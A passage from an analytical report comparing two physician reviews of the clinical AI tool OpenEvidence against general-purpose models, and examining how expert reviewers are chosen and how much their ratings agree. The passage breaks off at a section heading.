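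OpenEvidence had the lowest clarity score of the six systems, 2.84. The team concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The physicians' written comments on low-scoring answers only partly support this. OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers, and the physicians noted four factual errors in its answers, close to the three each for GPT-5.2 and Claude. However, it also received 12 complaints about missing safety-critical information, compared with 4 for GPT-5.2, and 15 about incomplete content, compared with 8. Comments were optional, so these counts are not error rates.

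The team also described correctness inconsistently. It told the referee that OpenEvidence's correctness was comparable to that of other systems, but told the editor that the same two tiers appeared on every dimension.

In a second round, the referee asked the team to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as a supplement, because the language models were still judging one another. The team agreed and added a sentence calling the blinded evaluation its "primary evidence". The NYU review's strength therefore depends mainly on the 100 queries, even though the 1,000 benchmark questions came first and drew much of the later criticism.

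### The Real-POCQi review

Three days after the NYU review came out, OpenEvidence approached other researchers about a new comparison, as the journalist Palmer reported in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (2026). These researchers, led by Jean Feng at the University of California, San Francisco, published their results less than two weeks later.

The queries came from more than seven million that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June. Feng and colleagues first sampled 100 queries from each of 36 specialties. Half of these queries included information about a patient. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded each query slightly to protect privacy. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded and 149 completed the review. Together they rated answers to 620 of the queries.

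Each physician received questions from their own specialty. For each question, the physician compared answers from two of the four systems, chosen at random, on five dimensions. The main analysis uses the verdicts of the two thirds of physicians who were assigned to see the text without citations. The table shows the win differences in percentage points.

| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
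|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

Every row adds up to zero, because one system's win is another's loss. A weak competitor therefore raises the other systems' figures, and GPT-5.5 came last on all five dimensions. OpenEvidence also outperformed Claude and Gemini in direct comparisons, so its lead wasn't due to GPT-5.5 alone. Many of its wins were narrow, though. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" as a win and "much worse" as a loss, its accuracy figure fell from +24.7 to +9.6.

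The physicians also compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence came first again, but its accuracy lead was smaller, at 14.1 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 25.3). On the other four dimensions, it led by 18.8 to 27.6 points.

### The designs side by side

| | NYU review | Real-POCQi review |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the queries | 100 from a hospital's GPT service | 620 from OpenEvidence, plus 187 from HealthBench |
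| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, February 2026 | OpenEvidence, 15 June 2026 |
| Access to the clinical tools | Browser, by hand | Programmed |
| Reviewers | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched to the question's specialty |
| Format | One answer at a time, scored 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
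| Dimensions in both | Correctness, completeness | Accuracy, completeness |
| Dimensions in one only | Safety, clarity | Clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
| Who collected the data | The hospital's researchers | OpenEvidence, under a plan agreed with outside researchers |

The number of reviewers and how well they matched the questions affect how reliable the ratings are, but don't obviously favour one kind of product. Each of the other differences could have helped one side.

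### Where the queries came from

Physicians choose a tool to suit the question. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model. If many physicians do the same, OpenEvidence's records will contain more look-ups, and a hospital's GPT records will contain more open-ended problems. A company can also tune its product to the questions it receives, which is why Feng and colleagues consider OpenEvidence's lead unsurprising.

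The published examples fit this explanation. One Real-POCQi question is what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass, which a good reference work can answer in a line. Feng and colleagues also excluded all follow-up questions and requests for translation, documentation and summaries. These exclusions make sense in a test of clinical reference tools, but they make the result less applicable to the other ways physicians use an assistant.

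The length of the queries may also matter. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher on the NYU review, told Palmer that NYU's physicians tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions in the Real-POCQi review were far longer. Yet each of the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues printed is a single sentence or phrase, and the longest has 30 words. If Oermann is right, either most of NYU's queries are very short or the examples leave out the longest OpenEvidence queries.

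The source of the queries may have given general-purpose assistants an advantage, though seemingly not GPT in particular. The NYU physicians had typed their queries into a GPT service, but Gemini scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on them, and Claude scored almost the same.

The HealthBench questions are the best available evidence on whether this difference could reverse the result on its own, because they came from neither OpenEvidence nor the hospital. OpenEvidence still led in accuracy on them, but by 10.6 points less than on its own users' queries. That reduction is less than half of the original lead, and it could be due to chance because the confidence intervals overlap.

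In the NYU review, however, OpenEvidence had fallen behind the general-purpose models on HealthBench. The samples were different, but both came from the same benchmark, so something other than the source of the queries must have contributed. The difference in grading may have played a part, since the NYU team used language models with HealthBench's rubrics, first GPT-4.1 and then a panel of three models, while the Real-POCQi review used physicians and no rubric. The age of the answers may also have mattered. The *Peer Review File* shows that the NYU team collected the clinical tools' benchmark answers between September and November 2025, but those of the updated general-purpose models in February 2026, which put the clinical tools at a disadvantage of several months.

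A third comparison used queries from outside both products. The ARISE network, a group of researchers who test medical AI, wrote more than 1,000 questions based on real requests to specialists and rated the harm each possible recommendation could do. Palmer reports that on the resulting benchmark, NOHARM, four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, while general-purpose models made them in 8.9% to 24.6%. This agrees with the Real-POCQi review. The NOHARM results don't contradict the NYU physicians' preferences, because a tool can avoid severe errors and still give answers that physicians find less clear or less complete.

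A direct test would have the same physicians rate the same systems on both sets of queries, in the same format. If OpenEvidence won on its own users' queries and lost on NYU's, the source of the queries would explain the reversal. Feng and colleagues have released their questions, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of self-preference in medical evaluation, used all 620 of them to test eight models. A direct comparison would also require NYU's queries, but the team has published only samples of them.

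### Versions of the systems

The Real-POCQi review used newer versions of GPT and Claude than the NYU review did. Newer versions are usually better, so this should have helped the general-purpose models, but they did worse.

Both groups tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the NYU team used a preview release. Both allowed it to search the web and set its randomness to zero. In February, the NYU physicians scored it 0.38 points higher than OpenEvidence, but in June, Feng and colleagues' physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five dimensions. A decline in the general-purpose models therefore can't explain the reversal, unless Google made the final release much worse than the preview.

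OpenEvidence may have improved enough between February and June to reverse the result. Outsiders can't tell how much the product changed, because the company gives no version number. The company had little time to prepare specifically for the new comparison, since the researchers used the version available on 15 June, three days after the NYU review appeared.

Physicians could settle this by comparing OpenEvidence's February and June answers to the same questions. The NYU team already has February answers to its 100 queries, so it would only need to collect new ones. If physicians clearly preferred the newer answers, both reviews might have been right about the product they tested.

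GPT's position changed the most. GPT-5.2 came second in the NYU review, while GPT-5.5 came last in the Real-POCQi review. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter than the competing answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which may have counted against it.

### Browser or programmed access

Developers of general-purpose models offer an application programming interface (API), through which a program can send hundreds of questions and save the answers. The NYU team had no such access to the clinical tools, so the researchers typed every question into a browser and copied the replies. OpenEvidence later gave Feng and colleagues access to its API, which they used to avoid the damaged formatting and missing text that copying from a web page can cause.

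Poor copying would mainly hurt clarity, and clarity is where OpenEvidence did worst in the NYU review. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general-purpose models, partly because its layout suits clinicians. One physician's opinion is weak evidence, but it raises the possibility that the reviewers saw a less readable version of OpenEvidence's answers than users do.

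If the overall score is the plain average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged (4 × 3.24 − 2.84) / 3 = 3.37 on the three dimensions other than clarity. With those scores unchanged, it would have needed 3.96 out of 4 for clarity to match Claude's overall score of 3.52. To match Gemini's 3.62, it would have needed 4.36, which the scale doesn't allow. Better formatting could have narrowed the gap, but it could have put OpenEvidence ahead of both only by raising the other scores too, for example if missing text had made answers look incomplete.

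The referee suggested giving all answers the same length or format. The NYU team refused, arguing in the *Peer Review File* that layout and length are part of what a clinician gets from a product. That is a good reason to show each product as its users see it, but a weaker one for comparing browser text with API text, because hospitals and physicians may see neither in quite that form.

Researchers could test the effect by collecting OpenEvidence's answers through both routes on the same day and asking physicians to compare them. This is easier now that OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health have given the ARISE researchers API access. The ARISE researchers had earlier typed 100 questions into the clinical tools by hand, so they have used both methods.

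### One answer at a time or two

A physician who reviews a single answer has to remember what it should contain, but one who compares two answers can use each to spot omissions in the other. In the bariatric surgery example, a reviewer might not notice that one answer omits the vitamin A test until they see it in the other. Comparison may therefore favour thorough answers more than isolated scoring does.

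The two formats can also produce different winners from identical opinions. Suppose system A earns a 4 on six questions and a 1 on the other four, while system B earns a 3 on all ten. A wins six comparisons and loses four, for a win difference of +20 points, but its average score is 2.8, compared with B's 3.0. A wins by one point and loses by two, and the win difference ignores the size of those gaps.

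This mechanism requires frequent, serious failures, and OpenEvidence's results show little sign of them. OpenEvidence refused at most 3% of the NYU queries. Even if every refusal had received the lowest score, that would have lowered its average by about 0.07 points, and it trailed Claude by 0.28. OpenEvidence also stayed in first place in the Real-POCQi review's strict analysis, which ignored small preferences. The format probably changed the size of the differences more than their direction.

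The NYU team could check part of this without recruiting anyone. It could identify which system had the higher average score on each query and convert the results into win differences. If OpenEvidence still lost, the arithmetic of the two formats would not explain the reversal. Seeing answers side by side might still affect physicians' judgments, and measuring that would require the same physicians to judge the same answers in both formats.

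### What the physicians rated

OpenEvidence cites the medical literature in its answers, and the company presents this as a main reason to trust them. The Real-POCQi physicians rated source quality and verifiability, and citations help an answer score well on both. The NYU physicians rated neither, but they did rate clarity, where OpenEvidence was weakest. The Real-POCQi review had no separate score for clarity. In each review, the criteria missing from the other helped the eventual winner.

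The choice of dimensions can't explain the whole disagreement, because both groups rated accuracy and completeness. In the Real-POCQi review, OpenEvidence led by 24.7 points on accuracy and 30.9 on completeness. In the NYU review it led on neither, although its correctness may have been close to that of the general-purpose models. The reviews therefore probably disagree less about accuracy than the headlines suggest. The NYU review found OpenEvidence about level or somewhat behind, and the Real-POCQi review found it ahead, often by a small margin.

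Physicians may also not have scored each dimension separately. In the main analysis, OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, although the physicians saw no citations. The answers sometimes name a guideline, which gave the physicians something to judge, but a good overall impression could also have raised the score. When a second group saw the citations, OpenEvidence's lead on source quality grew from 38.8 to 59.3 points.

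A panel could rate one set of answers on all seven dimensions and report each dimension separately, which would show whether the winner changes with the criteria. If it does, a hospital could give most weight to the criteria that matter for its use, such as how easy the sources are to check or how fast an answer is to read during a consultation.

### Who ran the study

OpenEvidence had a commercial interest in the result of the Real-POCQi review. It helped plan the data collection, supplied the queries, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers was affiliated with the company. They fixed the analysis in advance, and Feng carried it out without knowing which system was which.

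These precautions protect against bias in the analysis more than bias in the data. Although a statistician who doesn't know the systems' names can't favour one of them, the company could still have chosen the queries selectively without the statistician knowing. Selecting queries that the product handles well could reverse a result. The result could also depend on which physicians took part, since only about one in eighty of those contacted completed the review. But loyal users alone don't explain OpenEvidence's lead, because physicians without an account also rated its answers as more accurate, by 22.6 points.

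Other companies have published comparisons that their own products won. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) summarises 1,315 side-by-side evaluations in which physicians used their own questions. When the physicians had a preference, they favoured Doximity's assistant far more often, although in 67% of evaluations they called the preferred answer nearly the same or only a bit better. The result may be correct, but companies are more likely to publish comparisons they win.

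The NYU team collected the data itself and had no assistant of its own in the comparison. But it took the queries from its hospital's records and told the referees only that it had sampled them, not how. The hospital was already using a GPT service, which might lead its staff to prefer that style of answer.

An independent group could test the influence of both organisations by drawing a new random sample from each one's records and recruiting the physicians itself. If the group also collected all the answers through APIs on one day, it would remove the differences in version and access. It would need the companies' cooperation. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder and chief executive, told Palmer that the company would grant access case by case, and only if it could comment on how researchers used it. Wolters Kluwer also reviews each request, and UpToDate Expert AI does not appear in the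 NOHARM results.

### Objections and replies

Soon after the NYU review appeared, OpenEvidence argued on LinkedIn that the benchmarks were unreliable, as Kucharski recounts in *Benchmark bickering*. Its first objection was contamination. Nadler told Palmer that the study had compared models trained on the test answers with a model whose developers had chosen to leave those answers out of its training data. This is a serious objection to the MedQA and HealthBench results, and the NYU team acknowledged the risk in its paper, but it does not apply to the 100 hospital queries.

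OpenEvidence's own use of benchmarks weakens its in-principle objection to them. The company had already advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing examination when the NYU team began its work. In September 2026, Bruce reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company's Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA, one of the two public benchmarks in the disputed study.

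OpenEvidence objected that the team had not explained clearly how it selected the hospital queries. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and said the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for the right answer. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, told Palmer that calling general-purpose models better went beyond what the researchers had investigated. These objections have some merit, because outsiders can't check the full set of queries and the physicians relied on their own judgement of what was correct. The Real-POCQi review published its questions, but its physicians had no reference answers either.

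OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the company claimed that the NYU researchers had asked for API access to power a competing assistant for their hospital, and that the paper appeared after the company declined. The team had submitted the study on 1 December 2025, more than six months before publication, so the work was not a sudden reaction in June. The date doesn't show whether the researchers had asked for access before they began. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and the hospital required, but declined to comment further.

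Vishwanath and colleagues did disclose some interests in the 2025 version. Oermann owned shares in three companies and consulted for Google, whose Gemini model later received the highest score from the physicians. The rating physicians didn't know which answers came from Gemini, so this interest could not have influenced them directly. It could still have influenced the design, as OpenEvidence's interest could have influenced the design of the Real-POCQi review.

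Two outside researchers whom Spichak interviewed considered the 100 real queries the most convincing part of the NYU review. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies medical AI at MIT, was not surprised by the result, since large general-purpose models often overtake smaller specialised ones. But she thought a broad rating of answers would favour general-purpose models because they write more fluently. This advantage would help to explain OpenEvidence's low clarity score, and blinding would not remove it. It would not explain why physicians preferred OpenEvidence in the other review, where they also judged written answers. Rodman saw limitations in the NYU review but thought its methods were in line with other evaluation research.

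OpenEvidence criticized the study publicly and also wrote to the editors of *Nature Medicine* to demand a retraction and an apology. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the journal retracting or correcting the study.

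## Who counts as an expert reviewer, and how much do experts disagree?

Both June reviews relied on physicians, whose verdicts the researchers treated as better evidence than an automated score. This makes sense only if the reviewers know enough to catch mistakes and their verdicts depend more on the answers than on their own habits. Studies differ in whom they accept as an expert, and even highly qualified reviewers often rate the same answer differently.

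### Licence, specialty, experience and skill at rating

Suppose a hospital needs someone to judge answers about yearly blood tests after bariatric surgery. A professional licence shows that a physician has passed the required examinations, but a licensed dermatologist may not have dealt with copper deficiency since medical school. A specialist in endocrinology is more likely to know the current guidelines. Experience of the task is a separate qualification, which means having ordered these tests and treated patients based on the results. Even a reviewer with a long career may lack the skills needed for rating, which are reading closely, using a scale consistently and noticing what is missing.

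Feng and colleagues required each physician to have an active US licence and used a national registry to match the physician's specialty to the question. In the NYU review, twelve physicians rated randomly assigned answers, so a reviewer's specialty could match the question only by chance.

Some answers need more than one kind of expert. *Evaluating the role of large language models in supporting patient education*, a study of older GPT models, had physicists rate answers about radiation dose and technical matters, while physicians rated medical relevance. The physicists agreed with each other more closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.66 for the physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. This may be because questions about radiation dose are easier to check.

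There is less evidence about experience of the task. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, clinicians rated messages from an online therapy programme without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The five raters who no longer saw patients tended to favour the model's messages more than the others did, although never by more than one point out of five. This could be chance, because the group was so small and the study tested several other characteristics at the same time.

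### What experts notice and what they miss

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) compared subject experts with a model developer. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and a system built on a small open model answered them from the papers' text. The scientists and the developer then described the errors separately. Of the 49 different labels they used, 20 were common to both, 15 came only from the scientists and 14 came only from the developer.

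One question was about how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail and crucial information. The scientist identified the missing test and also labelled the error as chronological, because that test had come first. A developer can see from the scientist's comment what to fix. But the label counts don't show who found more of the real errors, because nobody had a complete list of them.

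In a second phase, ten other scientists commented freely on answers about their own papers, then went through a checklist of error types. Before seeing the checklist, all ten noticed misinterpretations of their work, but only one noticed invented citation details, after spotting mistakes in their own name. With the checklist, eight found such errors. The scientists had 10 to 45 years of research experience and knew the papers, so they didn't lack knowledge. They probably hadn't thought to check the references. Part of the improvement may also have come from looking at the answers a second time.

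Experts and lay people also want different things from an answer. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked dietitians, mathematics teachers, lay users and a language model to write criteria for judging answers. One question was about a breakfast cereal for someone managing their blood sugar. A dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% for both fibre and protein. A lay user asked for foods high in fibre, and the model wrote only that the explanation should include possible substitutes.

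The experts' lists had gaps too. Lay users asked for headings, bullet points and short answers, which the dietitians largely ignored. In mathematics, only the model checked whether the language suited the student's school year. Experts may therefore approve an answer that its intended readers find hard to use.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 prompts in each field. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and the psychologists 60%, but with lay users 80% of the time in both fields. When the prompt told GPT-4 to act as an expert, its agreement with the experts rose by four percentage points and its agreement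 with lay users fell by four.

The written reasons help explain the gap. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it used a few vague symptoms to tell a user what condition they probably had. The judge often missed such problems. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm a client.

Those models are now outdated, but newer judges can also differ from mental health experts. An updated version of *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as judges of simulated counselling transcripts in Japanese. All four gave higher overall scores than the expert panel, by 1.17 to 1.93 points on average. On two narrower counselling skills, Claude's average score was within a tenth of a point of the panel's.

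Expert reviews of chatbots began soon after ChatGPT's release. In *Credible Without Credit* (Peskoff and Stewart, 2023), ten experts in fields from quantum information to ballroom dancing each wrote ten questions and rated the answers of ChatGPT and YouChat, a chatbot built for web search. The experts gave 111 of the 200 answers one of the top two ratings for accuracy and 38 one of the bottom two. Coherence averaged 4.5 out of 5, so a reader outside the field would have had trouble telling the wrong answers from the right ones.

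Even here, the experts' ratings were not always reliable. A neuroscientist gave full marks for accuracy to an answer that cited a journal article neither she nor the researchers could find. Each field had only one expert, so Peskoff and Stewart could not measure whether a second would have agreed.

### Does the reviewer's specialty change the verdict?

The clearest evidence comes from a pilot study of Google's 2023 medical model, Med-PaLM 2, in *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025). The model, generalist physicians and specialists each answered real questions that physicians had sent to a consultation service, and both kinds of physician then ranked the answers. Specialists preferred the model's answers to the generalists' answers 65% of the time, while generalists rated the two about equally, so a study with only generalist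 reviewers would have found little difference between them.

In another comparison in the same study, both groups of reviewers preferred the specialists' answers to the model's about 60% of the time, so the reviewers' specialty made little difference. Where the groups differed, the results don't prove that the specialists were right, although the specialists may have noticed omissions in the generalists' answers that other generalists would also have made.

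In the HealthBench data, Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when they graded cases in their own specialty. But the data didn't include the physicians' specialties, so the researchers inferred them from the kinds of cases each physician usually graded. They warn that this test could easily have missed a real effect.

Neither June review tested whether specialty matching affects the ratings. Feng and colleagues consider matching a strength of their design, but leave it to future research to separate its effect from those of the queries and the rating format. They suspect that matching improves ratings of accuracy but may worsen ratings of clinical utility. Matched specialists plausibly gave the Real-POCQi review more reliable verdicts on accuracy, but this is still an assumption. Since the questions, answers and ratings are public, other researchers could ask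 non-specialists to make the same comparisons and see whether OpenEvidence still wins.

### Opposite impressions from the same ratings

The NYU physicians' ratings can look either chaotic or almost unanimous, depending on the statistic. When several physicians scored the same answer, 89% to 95% of their scores were within one point of each other. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20:

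alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is what would result from randomly reassigning all the ratings to the answers. An alpha of 0.15 means that the physicians disagreed 85% as much as expected.

Both figures are correct. On a scale from 1 to 4, two scores are rarely more than one point apart if most scores are 3 or 4. Suppose physicians give a 4 to 60% of answers, a 3 to 30%, a 2 to 8% and a 1 to 2%. Two physicians who assigned scores at random in these proportions would be within one point of each other 87% of the time. The NYU figure of 89% to 95% is therefore much weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. A low alpha is also less worrying than it seems, because physicians have few real differences in quality to agree about when nearly all the answers are good.

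A third statistic, Kendall's W, measures how closely several people's rankings match. Suppose twelve physicians each rank six systems from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). If all twelve rankings are identical, the best system's ranks add up to 12 and the worst system's to 72. If the rankings are random, every system's total will be close to 42. W is the sum of the squared distances of the actual totals from 42, divided by what that sum would be if all the rankings were identical. It runs from 0 to 1, and in the NYU review it was 0.651, which indicates fairly strong agreement about the order of the systems.

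Physicians who disagree about single answers can still agree about systems because averaging removes much of the noise, though not any bias the physicians share. Suppose system A's true average rating is 3.5 and system B's is 3.2, and single ratings scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.7. One rating of A will be higher than one rating of B only about 62% of the time. If a physician rates 25 answers from each system, about the number each NYU physician saw, A's average will be higher more than 90% of the time. With 300 ratings per system, as in the whole NYU review, B's average would almost never be higher.

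Feng and colleagues also counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one step of each other, on a five-step scale. By that definition, physicians who compared the same two answers agreed 74.1% to 76.9% of the time. In about a quarter of cases, their ratings were at least two steps apart, as when one physician finds A somewhat better and another finds B somewhat better.

Chance agreement is high here too. If 40% of verdicts are "about equal", 20% are "somewhat better" in each direction and 10% are "much better" in each direction, two random verdicts will be within one step of each other 66% of the time. The review's weighted kappa was 0.23 to 0.38 on four dimensions and 0.09 on verifiability. The weights were quadratic, so a gap of two steps counted four times as much as a gap of one. Feng and colleagues call the four higher values moderate to high, but on a widely used scale all four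 would be only fair.

| | NYU review | Real-POCQi review |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 1 to 4, for one answer | Five steps, for two answers |
| Ratings within one step | 89% to 95% | 74.1% to 76.9% |
| The same by chance, in the examples above | 87% | 66% |
| Agreement corrected for chance | alpha 0.10 to 0.20 | weighted kappa 0.09 to 0.38 |
| Agreement on the order of the systems | W 0.651 | no equivalent figure |

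The table shows that in both reviews a single physician's verdict on a single question was weak evidence. It doesn't show which panel was more reliable, because the scales, tasks and coefficients all differ. The Real-POCQi coefficients are less certain than the size of the study suggests. The 620 questions received an average of 1.9 ratings each, and two physicians who got the same question often saw different pairs of systems, so only some of the 1,156 comparisons could contribute to them.

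### When nearly every answer is acceptable

Kappa can be low when bad answers are rare, even if reviewers agree on most answers. In the earlier example, two physicians agreed on 90 of 100 answers, including 5 that both rejected, and their kappa was 0.44. If the assistant improved so that both physicians accepted 90 answers and each rejected 5 that the other accepted, they would still agree on 90, but their kappa would fall to about -0.05.

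Raw agreement is still 0.90, but each physician now accepts 95% of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance.

One common remedy is the prevalence-adjusted kappa, which always sets chance agreement at 0.50. Here it is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. This value is much higher, but it is only the raw percentage agreement on a different scale.

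Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose of the review. A buyer who wants to know roughly what share of answers is acceptable can be reassured by the 0.90, since both physicians rated 95% of answers acceptable. A safety team looking for dangerous answers should worry about the −0.05, because the physicians did not agree on a single one. Both results can be seen in the four counts behind the coefficients (90, 5, 5 and 0).

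Other agreement coefficients, such as Gwet's AC2, are less sensitive to rare categories. *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact* reports a median AC2 of 0.62 among three experts who rated health messages. It treats their ratings as a practical reference for testing LLM judges, not as a gold standard.

Agreement also varies with what reviewers are rating, so an overall agreement figure can hide a dimension on which the ratings are almost all noise. In *CDTD-Agent*, thirty senior clinicians rated advice about one diabetes patient on eight dimensions, and the intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.045 to 0.771. It was highest for whether the Western medical treatment was appropriate. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts rate emotional support from chatbots. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user,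 but 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view.

### Error, leniency and differences of practice

Two reviewers may disagree because one made a mistake, because one is stricter than the other, or because they are applying different but defensible standards. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Differences in leniency are the easiest to detect. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, four clinicians checked whether a model had named the right medical specialty for a diagnosis. One marked 9.15% of the model's choices as errors, while the other three averaged 0.68%. They did not all check the same cases, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a study that used only the strictest clinician would have reported an error rate more than ten times that of a study that used the other three.

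A reviewer's strictness affects the scores themselves more than comparisons between systems. If a physician takes half a point off every answer and rates all the systems equally often, the gaps between the systems' average scores stay the same. In a pairwise comparison, the same physician judges both answers, so overall strictness cancels out.

In the HealthBench data, differences in leniency between physicians explain very little of the variation in "met" and "not met" verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of that variation to consistent differences between physicians and 15.8% to differences between criteria. The remaining 81.8% depends on the case and how a particular physician responded to it at the time. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

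Some of that remainder is probably inconsistency by individual reviewers. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding between normal tissue and cancer, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. Organizers of a review can measure this with little extra work by showing each reviewer a few answers again some weeks later.

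Missing information is another cause of disagreement. HealthBench's physicians marked which prompts lacked necessary context or were ambiguously worded, and which raised unsettled medical questions. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing or ambiguous information, 13.4% of cases with only unsettled medical questions and 13.2% of cases with neither. If a prompt doesn't mention which weight-loss operation a patient had, one physician may assume a gastric bypass and another a gastric band, and each may be right about the patient they have in mind. More complete prompts might reduce disagreement, although these categories explained only about 3% of the variation.

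Experts also tend to disagree more when the task requires more speculation. In *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, six physicians and pharmacists rated model-written scenarios about HIV treatment. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.54 for scenarios about which things occur together, 0.46 for those about the effects of an intervention, and 0.33 for those about what would have happened under different circumstances.

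Finally, experts can disagree because their profession has no agreed answer. The American and British societies differ on who needs yearly zinc and copper tests, so an American and a British physician could rate the same answer differently without either making a mistake. A linguist in the study by Peskoff and Stewart gave an answer 2 out of 5 for accuracy and called it invalid, but added that some linguists would agree with it. Experts also have different personal standards. ChatGPT said that the opera singer Maria Callas was not American, but correctly gave her birthplace as New York. The opera expert gave this answer the lowest possible score, while a geoarchaeologist gave a 4 to answers that were basic but generally correct.

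Averaging ratings is a sensible way to handle reviewers' mistakes, but it can mislead when the profession is divided. If half the physicians consider an answer excellent and half consider it wrong, an average score of 2.5 out of 4 matches none of their opinions. A short written reason for each low rating would let readers distinguish mistakes from real disagreement.

### Time, training and adjudication

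Careful rating takes time, but the median submission in the Real-POCQi review took only 127 seconds. The two bariatric answers that Feng and colleagues reproduce total roughly 600 words, which an average adult reads in about two and a half minutes. Physicians can skim familiar material, and many answers may have been shorter, but 127 seconds leaves little time to look up a guideline. The researchers excluded 18 ratings that took less than 10 seconds. In GDPval, experts spent more than an hour on each comparison, though they were judging longer pieces of work.

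A hospital may want to measure quick verdicts, since physicians also read these answers quickly during a consultation. Quick verdicts are less suitable for detecting a wrong dose or an invented source, and more time is not always enough. The scientists who overlooked invented citations had two-hour sessions for answers to only twelve questions, and most of them found the errors only when they were given a checklist of what to look for.

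Training can give reviewers a common understanding of the scale. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, three specialists attended a training session and received a manual with examples for each criterion, then rated 120 answers about a rare nerve disease without discussing them. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine translation, 35 professional translators and 82 less specialised assessors reviewed examples and discussed difficult cases in a calibration session. Neither study compared trained reviewers with untrained ones, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured. Training can also raise agreement by teaching reviewers the organisers' preferences, which would not make their verdicts more accurate.

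Adjudication turns conflicting ratings into one verdict. Reviewers can discuss the case, as some annotators in *Beyond Prompts* did, or another expert can decide, as in MedQADE. Discussion works well when one reviewer has overlooked a fact that the other can point out, but less well when the reviewers' practices differ, because the more confident or senior reviewer may simply prevail.

Researchers can also discard the cases on which experts disagree, but this changes the test. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts who compared long research reports agreed with each other 55% of the time. The Kendall's tau between one automated metric's ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking was 0.40 on all the data and 0.60 on the cases where the experts agreed. The second figure fairly measures the metric's performance on clear cases, but a buyer comparing two good products will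 encounter many unclear ones.

In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts comparing pairs of AI-written research reports agreed 58% of the time, while an LLM judge agreed with a single expert 68% of the time. As in *EuroExec*, this doesn't show that the judge was better than the experts. If each pair has a correct verdict and each expert independently finds it 70% of the time, two experts would agree in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, and even a perfect judge would agree with a single expert only 70% of the time.

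On those assumptions, the judge's score was close to the highest possible. It also matched the majority of five experts on eight of the ten pairs. But ten pairs are very few, and the 95% confidence interval around the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. The assumptions may also be wrong, since some pairs of research reports may have no correct verdict.

### When the assistant knows more than its reviewer

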